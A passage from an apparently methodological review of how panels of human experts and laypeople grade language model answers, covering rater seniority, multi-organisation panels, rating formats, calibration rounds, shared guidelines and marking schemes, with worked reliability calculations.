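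Recipients' feelings are also a poor guide to some risks, because a patient may find a reply comforting without noticing that it strengthened a harmful belief. Chi and colleagues asked laypeople whether chatbot replies endorsed a distressed person's own view of events, for instance by agreeing that a friend had behaved badly. The majority of lay raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had found, although they correctly identified 86% of the replies that contained no endorsement. Laypeople also rated chatbots that played a friend and a therapist as similarly helpful, even though the "friend" endorsed the user's view more often and offered fewer alternative interpretations.

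#### Crowd grades that measure something else

Crowd raters may also respond to a different feature than the one researchers want to measure. SummEval, a benchmark of article summaries, has separate expert and crowd grades for the same summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that one automated grader's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' grades and 0.04 with the crowd's. A much larger model did not close the gap, and the experts' grades predicted the crowd's no better than the automated scores did.

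The experts' grades varied with the system that wrote the summary, while the crowd's varied mainly with the original article. Crowd raters may have been reacting partly to whether the article was interesting or easy to follow. If so, adding more crowd raters would give a steadier measure of the article but little information about the summary.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also reports that the crowd did not distinguish between the benchmark's four criteria. On consistency with the article, alpha between the crowd's median grade and the experts' grades was −0.35, while the automated grader Gemma 3 reached 0.65. On fluency, however, Gemma 3 (−0.38) matched the experts about as poorly as the crowd did (−0.39), so an automated grader that resembles experts on one criterion may not do so on another.

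Experts and non-experts can reach the same overall conclusion when the systems differ enough. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, patients and physicians both most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro best and Google Search worst, even though agreement between individual physicians was low (single-rater ICC 0.109). Patients alone could probably have picked the favourite system, but we could not tell from their ranking whether its medical advice was safe.

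### Testing whether seniors are more often right

None of the five medical comparisons shows directly that senior raters' grades are more valid. Neither a difference in severity nor closer agreement with an automated grader can show this. Bulla and colleagues' automated grader agreed slightly more closely with the ophthalmologist than with the resident on accuracy (kappa 0.788 against 0.745), but some of that difference was to be expected because it graded against the ophthalmologist's own reference answers.

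The hip study's data allow a better test of whether consultants grade more accurately than juniors. An independent panel had established the diagnosis for each case, and the system got 63 of the 74 right. If consultants do grade more accurately, they should give clearly lower marks for diagnostic precision to the 11 wrong assessments than to the 63 right ones, and the gap should be wider than the juniors' gap. Long and colleagues compare average grades, which combine right and wrong assessments. Researchers could run the same check on the blood count study's 26 wrong leading diagnoses, since that study also had a confirmed diagnosis for every patient.

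The consultants' 94.6% accuracy in making their own diagnoses is good indirect evidence of their ability to grade diagnoses, since a doctor who knows the diagnosis is better placed to recognise a wrong one. Long and colleagues caution that the confirmed diagnoses may partly reflect specialists' opinions, which would favour the consultants. Diagnostic accuracy also doesn't show whether consultants are better at judging clarity or empathy.

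The groups in all these comparisons are small, so the results are uncertain, and senior and junior raters usually differ in more than seniority. Senior raters may have trained under older guidelines, work in a different department or have helped to write the rubric. A stronger study would recruit seniors and juniors from the same specialty at several hospitals, have everyone grade the same answers, and include known errors, from obvious to subtle.

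### When to mix seniors, juniors and laypeople

A mixed panel is defensible when the reference label is meant to represent a mixed group. If a hospital wants to know how acceptable its doctors find a tool, residents should make up roughly the same share of the panel as of the tool's expected users. Mixing also works when different people grade different things, such as specialists checking the dose while patients judge whether they can understand the instructions. Differences in severity between raters don't distort a ranking of models if every rater grades every model.

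Averaging the groups together is harder to defend when they use the scale differently. In the hip study, the system's overall grade for diagnostic precision was 3.80 because the panel had five consultants and ten juniors. With equal numbers it would have been 3.95, and with consultants alone 4.39. A reader who sees only the 3.80 can't tell how much it depends on the mix of raters. Reporting a mean for each group solves this without any extra grading.

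Adding less knowledgeable raters can make the label worse on questions of fact. Suppose a panel decides diagnoses by majority vote, and its members make independent errors and are as accurate as the doctors in the hip study.

| Panel | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 consultant | 94.6% |
| 3 consultants | 99.2% |
| 1 consultant and 2 juniors | 90.9% |
| 3 juniors | 82.7% |
| 11 juniors | 95.5% |

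A consultant would do better alone than with two juniors who can outvote them. A panel would need eleven juniors to do slightly better than one consultant. Real raters make errors on the same hard cases, so larger panels would gain less than the table suggests.

Juniors can still save a consultant's time without having an equal vote. Two juniors could grade every answer independently and send a consultant the ones they disagree on. The consultant should also grade a random sample of the answers the juniors agree on, because two juniors who share a gap in their knowledge will agree on the wrong grade.

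## Panels drawn from several organisations or countries

Raters who work in the same place can share gaps and habits, just as juniors can, because they follow the same protocols, often learned from the same senior colleagues, and see similar patients or clients. A hospital that recently lost a lawsuit over a missed heart attack may want every patient with chest pain sent to the emergency department, and all its physicians may fail an answer that recommends a routine appointment. Lawyers at a firm that mostly acts for landlords may all prefer the same reading of a lease. These raters agree partly because of where they work, and equally qualified people elsewhere might grade the same answer differently. High agreement inside one organisation can therefore overstate how much experts in another would agree with a reference label.

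### How much error comes from the organisation

If a study recruits n raters from each of m organisations, the error variance of the panel's mean grade for one item is

error variance = V(organisation)/m + V(rater)/(mn)

V(organisation) measures how much organisations' typical grades for the same item differ, and V(rater) measures how much grades differ between colleagues within an organisation. Recruiting more colleagues reduces only the V(rater) term. The table uses 0.2 for V(organisation), 0.4 for V(rater) and 0.4 for the variance of real differences between items.

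| Panel of six | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Six raters from one organisation | 0.267 | 0.60 |
| Two from each of three organisations | 0.133 | 0.75 |
| One from each of six organisations | 0.100 | 0.80 |

A panel from a single organisation cannot get its error below 0.2, however many of its staff take part. Three raters from three different organisations are enough to reach 0.2.

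As with other errors that raters share, the ICC would not reveal the problem. With all six raters from one organisation, the single-rater ICC would come out at 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the Spearman–Brown formula would put the panel's reliability at 0.90, when it is really 0.60. (This assumes that organisations differ in how they react to particular items. An organisation that simply grades everything half a point low doesn't inflate agreement among its own raters, but its average grades will still be too low.)

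Spreading a panel out costs more, because each new hospital may need its own contract and ethics approval. If adding an organisation costs c times as much as adding a rater, the most efficient number of raters per organisation is

n = √(c × V(rater) / V(organisation))

With the variances above, that means two raters per organisation when c is 2 and four when c is 8.

### Whether colleagues really agree more

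The most direct evidence comes from sleep medicine. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten scorers from seven centres in Europe and Australia labelled 50 overnight recordings. They assigned each 30 seconds to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or dreaming sleep, and were told to follow the same manual without deviation. Three centres supplied two scorers each, and those three pairs had the highest kappas of the 45 possible pairs (0.85, 0.79 and 0.78). Kappa for the whole group was 0.71, and the lowest for any pair was 0.58.

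These figures imply that kappa averages about 0.81 between colleagues and 0.71 between scorers from different centres. If we treat kappa as a share of the variance, about 0.10 comes from the centre and 0.19 from the individual scorer, so the centre accounts for roughly a third of the error. The worked example above assumes the same proportion. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three pairs of colleagues, and one of those pairs also matched the majority verdict best, so its members may have agreed because they were good scorers. Nikkonen and colleagues think people read the same rules differently. To identify deep sleep, for instance, some scorers may measure the exact length of slow brain waves while others judge the overall look of the trace.

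Raters from the same organisation don't always agree more than the full panel, though. In *A Suture-specific Photo Score for Metopic Synostosis* (Gaillard, 2023), 26 surgeons graded photographs of children with a condition that gives the forehead a wedge shape. The single-rater ICC for the total score was 0.67 across the whole panel. Five centres had at least two surgeons on the panel, and the ICC was between 0.69 and 0.81 in four of them but 0.29 in the fifth (95% interval −0.07 to 0.59).

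Researchers who review medical evidence face a similar problem when they grade clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in a trial distorted its result. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, took 50 trials from 50 published reviews. Three reviewers graded each trial with the same standard tool the review authors had used, without seeing the original grades, and then settled their differences. The median kappa between this panel and the review authors was 0.28 across the tool's five sections and its overall verdict. For the overall verdict alone, it was 0.36, compared with 0.56 among the panel members.

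That gap is larger than it looks. An agreed verdict should contain less individual error than one reviewer's grade, so two teams' verdicts ought to match more closely than two individuals' do. If individual error were the only problem and the original teams had two reviewers each, a kappa of 0.56 between individuals would imply about 0.75 between teams. The shortfall suggests that the teams were applying different standards. The original authors were more lenient, rating 12% of the trials as high risk against the panel's 22%, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest that authors have an incentive to find the trials in their own reviews sound. The panel also looked up trials in public registries, which some of the original teams may not have done. (The original grades came from 50 separate teams, so the 0.28 compares one team with many others, not two teams with each other.)

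*Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments* (Hartling, Hamm and Milne, 2012), a US government report, compared four review centres. Two reviewers at each centre graded 30 trials with an earlier version of the tool and agreed on their verdicts. The centres' verdicts generally matched less well than individual reviewers' grades did. On how a trial had generated its random sequence, for example, agreement was "substantial" between individuals but only "moderate" between centres. The reviewers had usually found the same information but interpreted it differently. In one trial, patients knew which treatment they were getting but the people assessing the outcome did not. Two centres rated the risk from this as low, one as unclear and one as high.

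Part of that drop may arise because Hartling and colleagues compared individual reviewers on a different set of trials and with a more lenient, weighted kappa. Still, reaching a consensus should have raised agreement, and it did not. Discussion within a centre can correct one reviewer's slip, but not an interpretation of the rubric that both reviewers share.

### International panels and model answers

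None of those raters were grading language models. The closest study that did use an international panel is *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* (Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou, 2026). Ten rheumatologists from Greece, Germany and Denmark graded four models' answers to 54 questions about pregnancy and family planning in women with rheumatic diseases, all using the same European guideline as the standard. Fleiss' kappa was between −0.04 and 0.06, which is about chance level. The ICCs were much higher, at 0.26 to 0.69, but they are for the mean of all ten raters' scores. For a single rater they would be only about 0.03 to 0.18.

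The answers were fairly similar in quality, which lowers any agreement coefficient. Vossen and colleagues also mention regional guidelines, thin evidence behind some recommendations and different uses of the five-point scale as possible causes of disagreement. They don't report agreement by country, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from differences between countries.

The paper also presents Kendall's W, which measures how consistently a group of judges ranks a set of things, as agreement between the rheumatologists. But the published degrees of freedom (nine) imply that the calculation ranked the ten rheumatologists on each answer, rather than ranking the 54 answers. If so, a high W means that the same rheumatologists were consistently stricter than the others. W was highest for DeepSeek's answers, at 0.46 to 0.55, so steady differences in severity probably explain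 much of the disagreement about them. Those differences could be national or personal, which the researchers could investigate using the existing grades by comparing pairs of raters from the same country with pairs from different countries.

National differences may also affect automated graders. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, compared one automated grader with medical experts in three languages. The concordance coefficient was 0.77 for Thai answers, 0.56 for Chinese and 0.11 for Japanese. Each figure comes from only 15 questions. Both the answers and the experts differed by language, so the cause could be the experts' standards, how well the grader processes the language or the answers. Even so, an automated grader that matches experts in one country may not match experts in another.

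### The smallest study that would measure the difference

No published study of language model answers seems to report agreement within organisations separately from agreement between them, though some have a mix of raters that would allow it. JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark, used 11 law-firm attorneys and 40 recruited through a data company. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 29 of the 108 physicians were from Kenya, although they graded records of patient visits instead of model answers. The paper gives kappas of 0.22 to 0.29 for the whole group.

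The smallest balanced design needs two organisations, two raters from each, and one set of answers that all four grade independently with the same rubric. This gives two pairs of raters from the same organisation and four pairs from different organisations. The average covariance between grades in the same-organisation pairs minus the average in the different-organisation pairs estimates V(organisation). With the variances used earlier, grades would correlate at 0.6 within an organisation and 0.4 between organisations, and the difference matches the earlier figure of 0.2.

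With 100 answers, or 400 grades, the standard error of that estimate would be about 0.06. With 30 answers it would be about 0.11, too large to distinguish 0.2 from zero reliably. The raters should also have the same specialty and similar seniority. Otherwise, an apparent difference between two hospitals could be a difference between surgeons and oncologists.

A panel drawn from two organisations can only show how much those two differ. Two hospitals in one city may recruit from the same medical school and grade almost identically, while a hospital abroad grades quite differently. Describing hospitals in general would require more of them, perhaps six with two raters each. If every rater graded the same 100 answers, that would come to 1,200 grades, which is feasible for a well-funded benchmark. Using one rater from each of 12 hospitals would give a more accurate mean for the same number of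 grades, but researchers couldn't separate the hospital's influence from the rater's.

### What a wide panel shows about contested questions

Every two years, breast cancer specialists meet at the St. Gallen conference to vote on treatment questions that the evidence doesn't settle. The 2025 panel had 70 members from many regions and disciplines. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026), in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, put 81 of its questions to four models and checked how often each model picked the panel's most popular option. They measured the strength of the panel's consensus as

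consensus strength = 100 × (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the share of votes for the leading option and k is the number of options. A score of 0 means an even split and 100 means unanimity.

The models matched the panel less than half the time where consensus was weak, and 75% to 100% of the time where it was nearly unanimous. Individual specialists also match their own panel's verdict less often where consensus is weak, so the models' lower scores there do not by themselves show that they fail on hard questions. If 40% of the specialists choose the leading option out of four, consensus strength is 20, and a specialist picked at random has a 40% chance of having chosen it. A model that matches the panel 40% of the time on such questions is doing as well as a typical member. Oseledchyk and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, which would have matched the panel 29.8% of the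 time, against the models' 58.6%. A comparison with individual specialists would be more informative for the contested questions.

On 40 of the questions, at most two of the four models chose the panel's leading option. One of the authors, an oncologist, reviewed the models' reasoning on these questions and judged it inferior on 18, defensible on 14 and insightful on 8. This is one person's opinion, but if it is roughly right, more than half of these mismatches with the panel did not indicate a bad answer.

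A panel from one hospital might not have revealed any of this disagreement. If the hospital's protocol called for the second most popular option, its specialists might all have chosen it, and every model that gave the most popular answer would have been marked wrong. The melanoma study has this risk because its main reference was one hospital's tumour board.

Oseledchyk and colleagues point out that experts' votes reflect their clinical experience, their tolerance for risk and sometimes their ties to drug companies. Recruiting from more countries won't remove the companies' influence if the same companies court specialists in all of them.

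### When local standards are the right ones

Treating differences between organisations as error is wrong for a tool that only one organisation will use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports a study of AI Consult, which checks clinicians' records at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya and warns them about possible mistakes. Early versions gave too many severe warnings about missing details in patients' histories. The details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have changed Penda's way of working too much, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. Clinicians also asked for advice that followed Kenyan guidelines and included drugs they could get locally. A panel of specialists from wealthy hospitals might have marked the tool down for meeting these local needs.

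When the target is one hospital's own standard, the error formula changes because the hospital's difference from other hospitals is part of the correct grade. With the same variances as before, six raters from that hospital have an error variance of 0.067. A panel with one rater from each of six hospitals, including that one, is the best of the three for a general claim, but here it has the highest error variance, 0.233.

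An organisation can set the standard for its own decisions, such as which drugs it stocks, when it refers patients and how much its staff write down, but not for facts such as whether a dose is safe. The rubric can grade the two separately. For *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a set of medical questions from across Africa, clinicians graded both whether an answer was correct and whether it was "localized". Separate grades let outside experts check the facts while local staff judge whether the answer suits their setting.

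Outsiders can also apply some local standards if someone explains them. In the Kenyan study, the researchers told all 108 physicians that the visits took place in primary or urgent care in Kenya and described the resources available there. A briefing like this helps with facts, such as whether a clinic has an X-ray machine, but probably less with unwritten habits.

In-house raters may also want the tool to pass, especially if they helped to choose or build it, just as the review authors may have wanted their trials to look sound. A hospital could guard against this by asking one or two outside specialists to grade a sample of the answers its staff passed, for safety and accuracy only. If the developer later offers the tool to other hospitals, each will need to grade its own sample, because the original grades for local fit won't transfer.

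## Experiments on the form of the rating task

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. The same raters can agree closely about one quality of an answer and hardly at all about another, so researchers need to settle the question and the rating format before they choose a panel size.

Two studies mentioned earlier show how wide the range can be. Chi and colleagues had two trained raters judge three qualities of each chatbot reply. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, physicians judged whether answers were correct and how difficult the questions were. The last column shows the result of the panel-size formula when each coefficient is treated as the reliability of one rater.

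| What the raters judged | Agreement | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| How far a reply soothed the person | 0.80 | 1 |
| How far it offered another way to see the problem | 0.69 | 2 |
| How far it endorsed the person's own view | 0.40 | 6 |
| Whether a clinical answer was correct | 0.60 | 3 |
| How difficult the clinical question was | 0.21 | 16 |

Some of this range may be due to chance, and the replies may have varied more in some qualities than in others. But a pilot study on one quality is a poor guide to the panel needed for another.

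### Grading whole answers or single sentences

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) kept the questions the same and changed the rating format. The study took 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app and collected three answers to each, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six other physicians, with 3 to 15 years of experience in patient care, graded the 300 answers. Three of them graded each answer.

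In the whole-answer format, a physician read the answer and rated its correctness, relevance and communication of risks on a five-point scale. In the sentence format, the physician saw the same answer with one sentence highlighted and judged only that sentence. The physician did this for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. Each physician used both formats on the same answers, and the researchers varied which came first.

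They then merged the five points into three and calculated Randolph's kappa. They scored the sentence grades both directly and combined into a single verdict on the answer. In the combined verdict, an answer was incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and relevant if any sentence was relevant.

| Quality | Whole answers | Sentences (two ways of scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
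| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a single sentence against medical knowledge, but that relevance depends on the whole answer. One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it could affect a baby. A sentence about using two forms of birth control doesn't answer either question, but it is useful advice in an answer that has just warned of birth defects. Physicians could reasonably disagree about whether that sentence is relevant while agreeing that the whole answer is.

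The gain on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because Randolph's kappa stays high when nearly everything passes. In the sentence format, the average correctness scores were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians' answers. If these are roughly pass rates, raters who passed items at random at the same rate would get a kappa of about 0.90 on a three-point scale and 0.87 on a two-point one. The six physicians' kappa was barely higher. They agreed that there were few errors, but the figures don't show that they would agree on where the errors were. Testing that would require answers with more mistakes.

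Physicians agreed poorly on risk disclosure in both formats. To grade this, a physician has to notice what an answer leaves out, and each may have a different list of risks in mind. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks.

The physicians regraded six answers at the end of the study, and their whole-answer grades for risks matched their earlier ones only 47% of the time. A kappa of 0.24 on a three-point scale corresponds to about 49% agreement between different physicians. In this small sample, physicians therefore agreed with each other about as often as with their own earlier grades, so much of the disagreement may come from an unclear question rather than differences in medical opinion. In the sentence format, physicians matched their own earlier grades more often for risks (67%), but less often for correctness (86%, against 97% for whole answers) and relevance (64%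 against 86%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

#### The format changed the ranking

The physicians' answers scored lowest for correctness in the whole-answer format (0.78) and highest in the sentence format (0.99). They were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues think that raters confused length with quality when they saw the whole answer, and that the sentence format gave fairer results.

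That may be right, but a short answer can omit something important, and a rater who sees only one sentence at a time may have no way to penalize the omission. The sentence format can also hide errors that are visible only when sentences are compared, such as two conflicting doses. The study had no independent record of which answers were correct, so it can't show which ranking was more accurate.

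#### Grading only some of the sentences

Grading an answer sentence by sentence took nearly twice as long as grading it as a whole, at 460 seconds per answer against 239. Grading only three of the six sentences takes about as long as grading the whole answer. The average grade from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with the average from all six, and the physicians' grades varied less than whole-answer grades for correctness and risks, but slightly more for relevance.

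The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three sentences are among the six. It would be about 0.71 even if the quality of each sentence were unrelated to that of the others. Agreement hardly fell, which is a better argument for the shortcut.

Grading three sentences per answer may be enough to estimate a model's average accuracy, but not to establish that an individual answer is safe. If one of an answer's eight sentences gives a dangerous dose, a physician who grades three at random will see it 37.5% of the time.

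### Scoring with a rubric or choosing between two answers

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two other formats on legal work and could test validity as well as agreement. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, graded a language model's work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause or drafting questions for a client interview.

The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write each piece of work at an "intermediate", "good" or "excellent" level on six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgement, so they knew the intended order before any lawyer saw the work. Two lawyers who both preferred the intermediate version would agree perfectly but be wrong by this standard.

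For each task, a lawyer saw one version at each level. In the rubric format, they scored each version against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. In the pairwise format, they compared the versions two at a time and chose the better one, with no ties allowed. Each lawyer switched formats from task to task and never used both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

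| Result | Rubric | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where "good" beat "intermediate" | 60% | 93% |
| Tasks where "excellent" beat "good" | 53% | 83% |
| Tasks where "excellent" beat "intermediate" | 57% | 97% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgements that favoured the better version | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.74 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

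The first four rows combine all the lawyers who worked on a task, about 17 per format, which makes the gap look larger than it was for any one lawyer. Individual lawyers chose the better version only 66.9% of the time. If 17 lawyers each had that accuracy and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 93% of the time, which is close to the observed result.

By the same arithmetic, the format can greatly affect how many raters a panel needs. Three lawyers choosing between two versions would reach the right majority decision 74% of the time. If each rubric comparison counts as a vote that is right 54.2% of the time, a panel would need about 60 lawyers to match that.

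#### How much of the advantage was length

The "excellent" versions tended to be longer, so lawyers could have identified many of them by length alone. To test this, the researchers produced new versions with the lengths reversed and repeated 300 comparisons. The share of choices favouring the "excellent" version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If reversing the lengths reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, the lawyers would favour the better version 57% of the time when both were equally long, which is the midpoint of the two figures. This isn't much higher than the rubric's 54.2%, though the comparison is rough because the follow-up left out the pairs of "good" and "intermediate" versions, and length may have affected the rubric scores too. On the same assumption, about two-thirds of the lawyers' apparent ability to recognise quality in these comparisons was tied to length.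 Yang and colleagues point out that longer work may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting it to a set length could have changed its quality in other ways.

The rubric's poor result also has more than one explanation. In about three-quarters of comparisons, versions written at different levels earned the same score on a given criterion. The rubrics mostly measured whether the work covered certain points, and a strong model may cover them even when told to write at an intermediate level. In that case the similar scores were correct, and the versions differed mainly in things the rubric wasn't meant to measure. The researchers had checked the levels by asking GPT-5.4 to choose between adjacent versions, and it chose the intended one 67% to 69% of the time. This check was also a pairwise comparison, so it may have favoured the pairwise format.

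#### Agreement and experience

Yang and colleagues could measure agreement properly only for the rubric. Lawyers rarely saw the same text, because the model had written 50 versions for each task and level. On the 206 occasions when rubric scores overlapped, agreement was 0.442. No two lawyers compared the same pair of texts, but when two lawyers compared the same two levels of a task, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. This is close to the 55.7% expected if each lawyer independently picked the better version two-thirds of the time, so the lawyers seem to have shared few preferences beyond the intended one for the better version.

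The paper doesn't give separate results for the law-firm lawyers and those recruited through a data company, so it can't show whether colleagues at one firm judged alike. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the better version 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more, a group of only about seven. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or may have valued things that the instructions to the model didn't cover.

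### Pairwise comparison by the same experts on the same items

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of agreement. In this study, 15 art experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as brush technique and composition, with five experts for each of three types of painting. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs.

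Agreement between the experts' rankings (Kendall's W) was 0.697 when they scored answers and 0.795 when they compared them. These values correspond to average rank correlations between two experts of about 0.62 and 0.74. If we treat these correlations as the reliability of one expert, a panel would need six experts who score or four who compare to reach a reliability of 0.9.

The experts agreed more when comparing than when scoring, but they made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 scores. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Paintings are also very different from medical or legal advice, and the gap in agreement was largest on subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

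Comparisons avoid the problem of raters differing in severity, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same winner. But they don't show whether the winner is good. For example, a lawyer can prefer one memo to another when both misstate a deadline. Zhao and colleagues therefore set the scale with scores that the experts agreed on, and used comparisons to put the paintings in order.

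The time saving can also disappear as the number of models grows. Comparing every pair of answers from three models takes three judgements, the same as scoring each answer. With ten models, it takes 45 judgements instead of ten. At the lawyers' speeds, the two formats would take about the same time with six models, while with ten, comparisons would take about 86 minutes per task and rubric scores about 47. Researchers can reduce the number of comparisons by skipping some pairs, as Zhao and colleagues did with half of theirs.

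### Calibration rounds and guideline screening

Researchers can also keep the format and prepare the raters better. An appendix to *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on Thomson Reuters' language models, describes a procedure for this with two main parts.

Before any expert sees the task, a language model drafts the guidelines, and people revise them against a list of common faults, including ambiguous definitions, unclear scales and missing edge cases. A language model then checks the revised draft for remaining faults. The list comes from earlier research, which found at least one such fault in 77% of the guidelines it examined from major conferences on language technology.

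The calibration round comes next:

1. The experts independently grade a small set of items, which the researchers have chosen to include varied and difficult cases.
2. The experts discuss their disagreements, and a neutral expert decides where two of them can't settle one.
3. The researchers revise the guidelines and release the full set of items for independent grading.
4. The researchers measure agreement and send only the disputed items back for discussion. The agreed grades become the reference labels.

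Chen and colleagues say that they have found this procedure effective, and that skipping calibration is the most common cause of low agreement, but their appendix gives no agreement figures from before and after its use. The steps are sensible, and screening takes little expert time. But the three psychiatrists described earlier still agreed poorly after spending 90 minutes on a rubric and practice examples.

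In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven raters independently coded a set of language model responses, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded the responses independently again. The researchers compared both rounds with labels from three experts to calculate how much each rater improved. A stronger test would use new responses in the second round, because raters may remember what the group decided about the old ones. It would also include raters who did not attend a workshop, since practice alone could improve their coding.

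### When training hides real disagreement

Training can make raters agree more while making their labels worse. Suppose the real differences between answers have a variance of 1, and three raters each make independent errors with a variance of 1. The single-rater ICC is then 0.50, and the error variance of the panel's mean is 0.33.

The raters then attend a workshop and adopt the trainer's reading of the rubric. Their individual error variance falls to 0.3, but they now share the trainer's mistakes, which have a variance of 0.4. The shared mistakes raise the ICC to 0.82, but they also raise the error variance of the mean to 0.50 (0.4 plus 0.3/3). The workshop would therefore look like a success in a study that reported only the ICC.

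A workshop, like adjudication, can properly correct a misreading of the scale or settle a question of fact. But if physicians disagree about whether a cautious answer is better than a direct one and are trained to give the same grade, their grades only reflect the view of whoever wrote the guidelines. An organisation may adopt that view as a rule for its own product, but it can't then cite the raters' agreement as evidence that physicians in general support the rule.

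The procedure in *Thomson* offers some protection because experts grade independently before discussion. Researchers can publish the agreement between those first grades and record why each disputed grade changed. Agreement after discussion should not go into the panel-size formula, because the formula assumes independent errors.

Researchers could also test whether training improves raters' grades by giving them answers with known errors before and after it, using new answers each time. If the raters agree more with each other and catch more of the errors, the training has improved their grades. If they agree more but catch no more errors than before, they may just have learned to grade alike.

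## Experiments and studies on the materials raters consult

Like training, a document that all raters consult while grading can bring their grades closer together. Raters may use a shared guideline or marking scheme, a reference answer, sources they look up themselves, or a grade suggested by an AI system. These materials can make grades more valid by supplying facts that raters didn't know, but they can also contain mistakes, which the whole panel may repeat if everyone sees the same material.

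### Shared guidelines

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested models on 50 questions about the German guideline for oral cancer. Two people extracted the correct answers from the guideline's March 2021 edition. Three other reviewers, all with expertise in oral and maxillofacial surgery, then graded 900 model answers from 1 to 5 with the extracted answer beside each one. A 5 for accuracy meant the answer matched the guideline completely.

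The ICC for the three reviewers' average grade was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity, which imply about 0.89 and 0.48 for a single reviewer. This difference is weak evidence that the guideline improved agreement, even though it could help with accuracy and not with clarity. Nearly every answer was clear (the models' averages ran from 4.76 to 4.92), and a narrow range lowers an ICC. The published standard deviations suggest that one reviewer's grade typically missed the panel's true value by about 0.4 points on accuracy and 0.3 on clarity, so the reviewers were slightly closer together on clarity despite the lower ICC.

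The guideline probably helped raters agree, because seventeen of the questions asked how strongly it recommends something, which few surgeons would remember exactly. But nobody graded without the extracted answers, so the study can't show how much they raised agreement. Sharing a guideline also doesn't guarantee agreement. The ten rheumatologists who used one European guideline agreed only at about chance level.

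The guideline also did not keep the grades steady over time. In a second round, the three experts graded 650 answers with all citations removed. Their agreement was again very high (average ICC 0.965), but the grade for a chatbot with access to the guideline rose from 3.80 to 4.78. Even without citations, the experts correctly guessed 98.5% of the time whether an answer came from a model with guideline access, and Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the experts expected those answers to be better.

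Expectation can't fully explain the scores, because all 650 answers averaged 4.41. Even if every answer written with outside help had scored a perfect 5, the five unaided models would have needed to average about 3.5, and four of them had averaged only 2.7 in the first round. The experts seem to have become more generous as a group, which an ICC calculated within one round can't detect.

#### When the guideline is out of date

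The models in the first round answered in late 2025, more than four years after this edition of the guideline appeared. An answer based on newer evidence could have lost marks for contradicting the guideline, although the paper doesn't report whether this happened.

Suppose, for example, that a 2021 guideline recommends that surgeons stop a drug five days before an operation, but later evidence shows that two days is right. One model answers "two days" and another answers "five days". Three raters who consult the 2021 guideline all mark the first answer wrong and the second right. They agree perfectly, but their reference labels are false, and the model with the outdated answer ranks above the one with the correct answer.

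Now suppose the three raters grade from memory, and each has an independent 80% chance of knowing the new rule. Any two of them would agree only 68% of the time, but the majority would be right 89.6% of the time. Removing the outdated guideline would therefore lower agreement while making the panel's grades more accurate. With an up-to-date guideline, the raters would all agree and be right. A shared guideline should raise agreement whether or not it is correct, but it raises validity only when it is correct and covers the case being graded.

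### Marking schemes

A marking scheme also specifies how many points to deduct for each fault. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.76.

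The scheme may have been easier to apply in this study than it would be in practice, because the researchers made each solution by taking a correct proof and planting errors that matched particular deductions in the scheme. Real solutions can contain errors that no scheme covers, or reach the result by a different method, and experts would then have to decide for themselves how many points to deduct.

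Planted errors give researchers an intended grade to compare with the experts' grades. In a second set, a language model planted the errors, and two experts graded 50 of the solutions. Their grades were never more than a point apart, but on 17% of the solutions they were more than a point from the intended grade. Either the model planted a different error than intended, or both experts misjudged the same solution. The reported figures don't show which happened, but they show that two experts using a common scheme can agree closely on a grade that someone else would dispute.

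#### Graders who write their own rubrics

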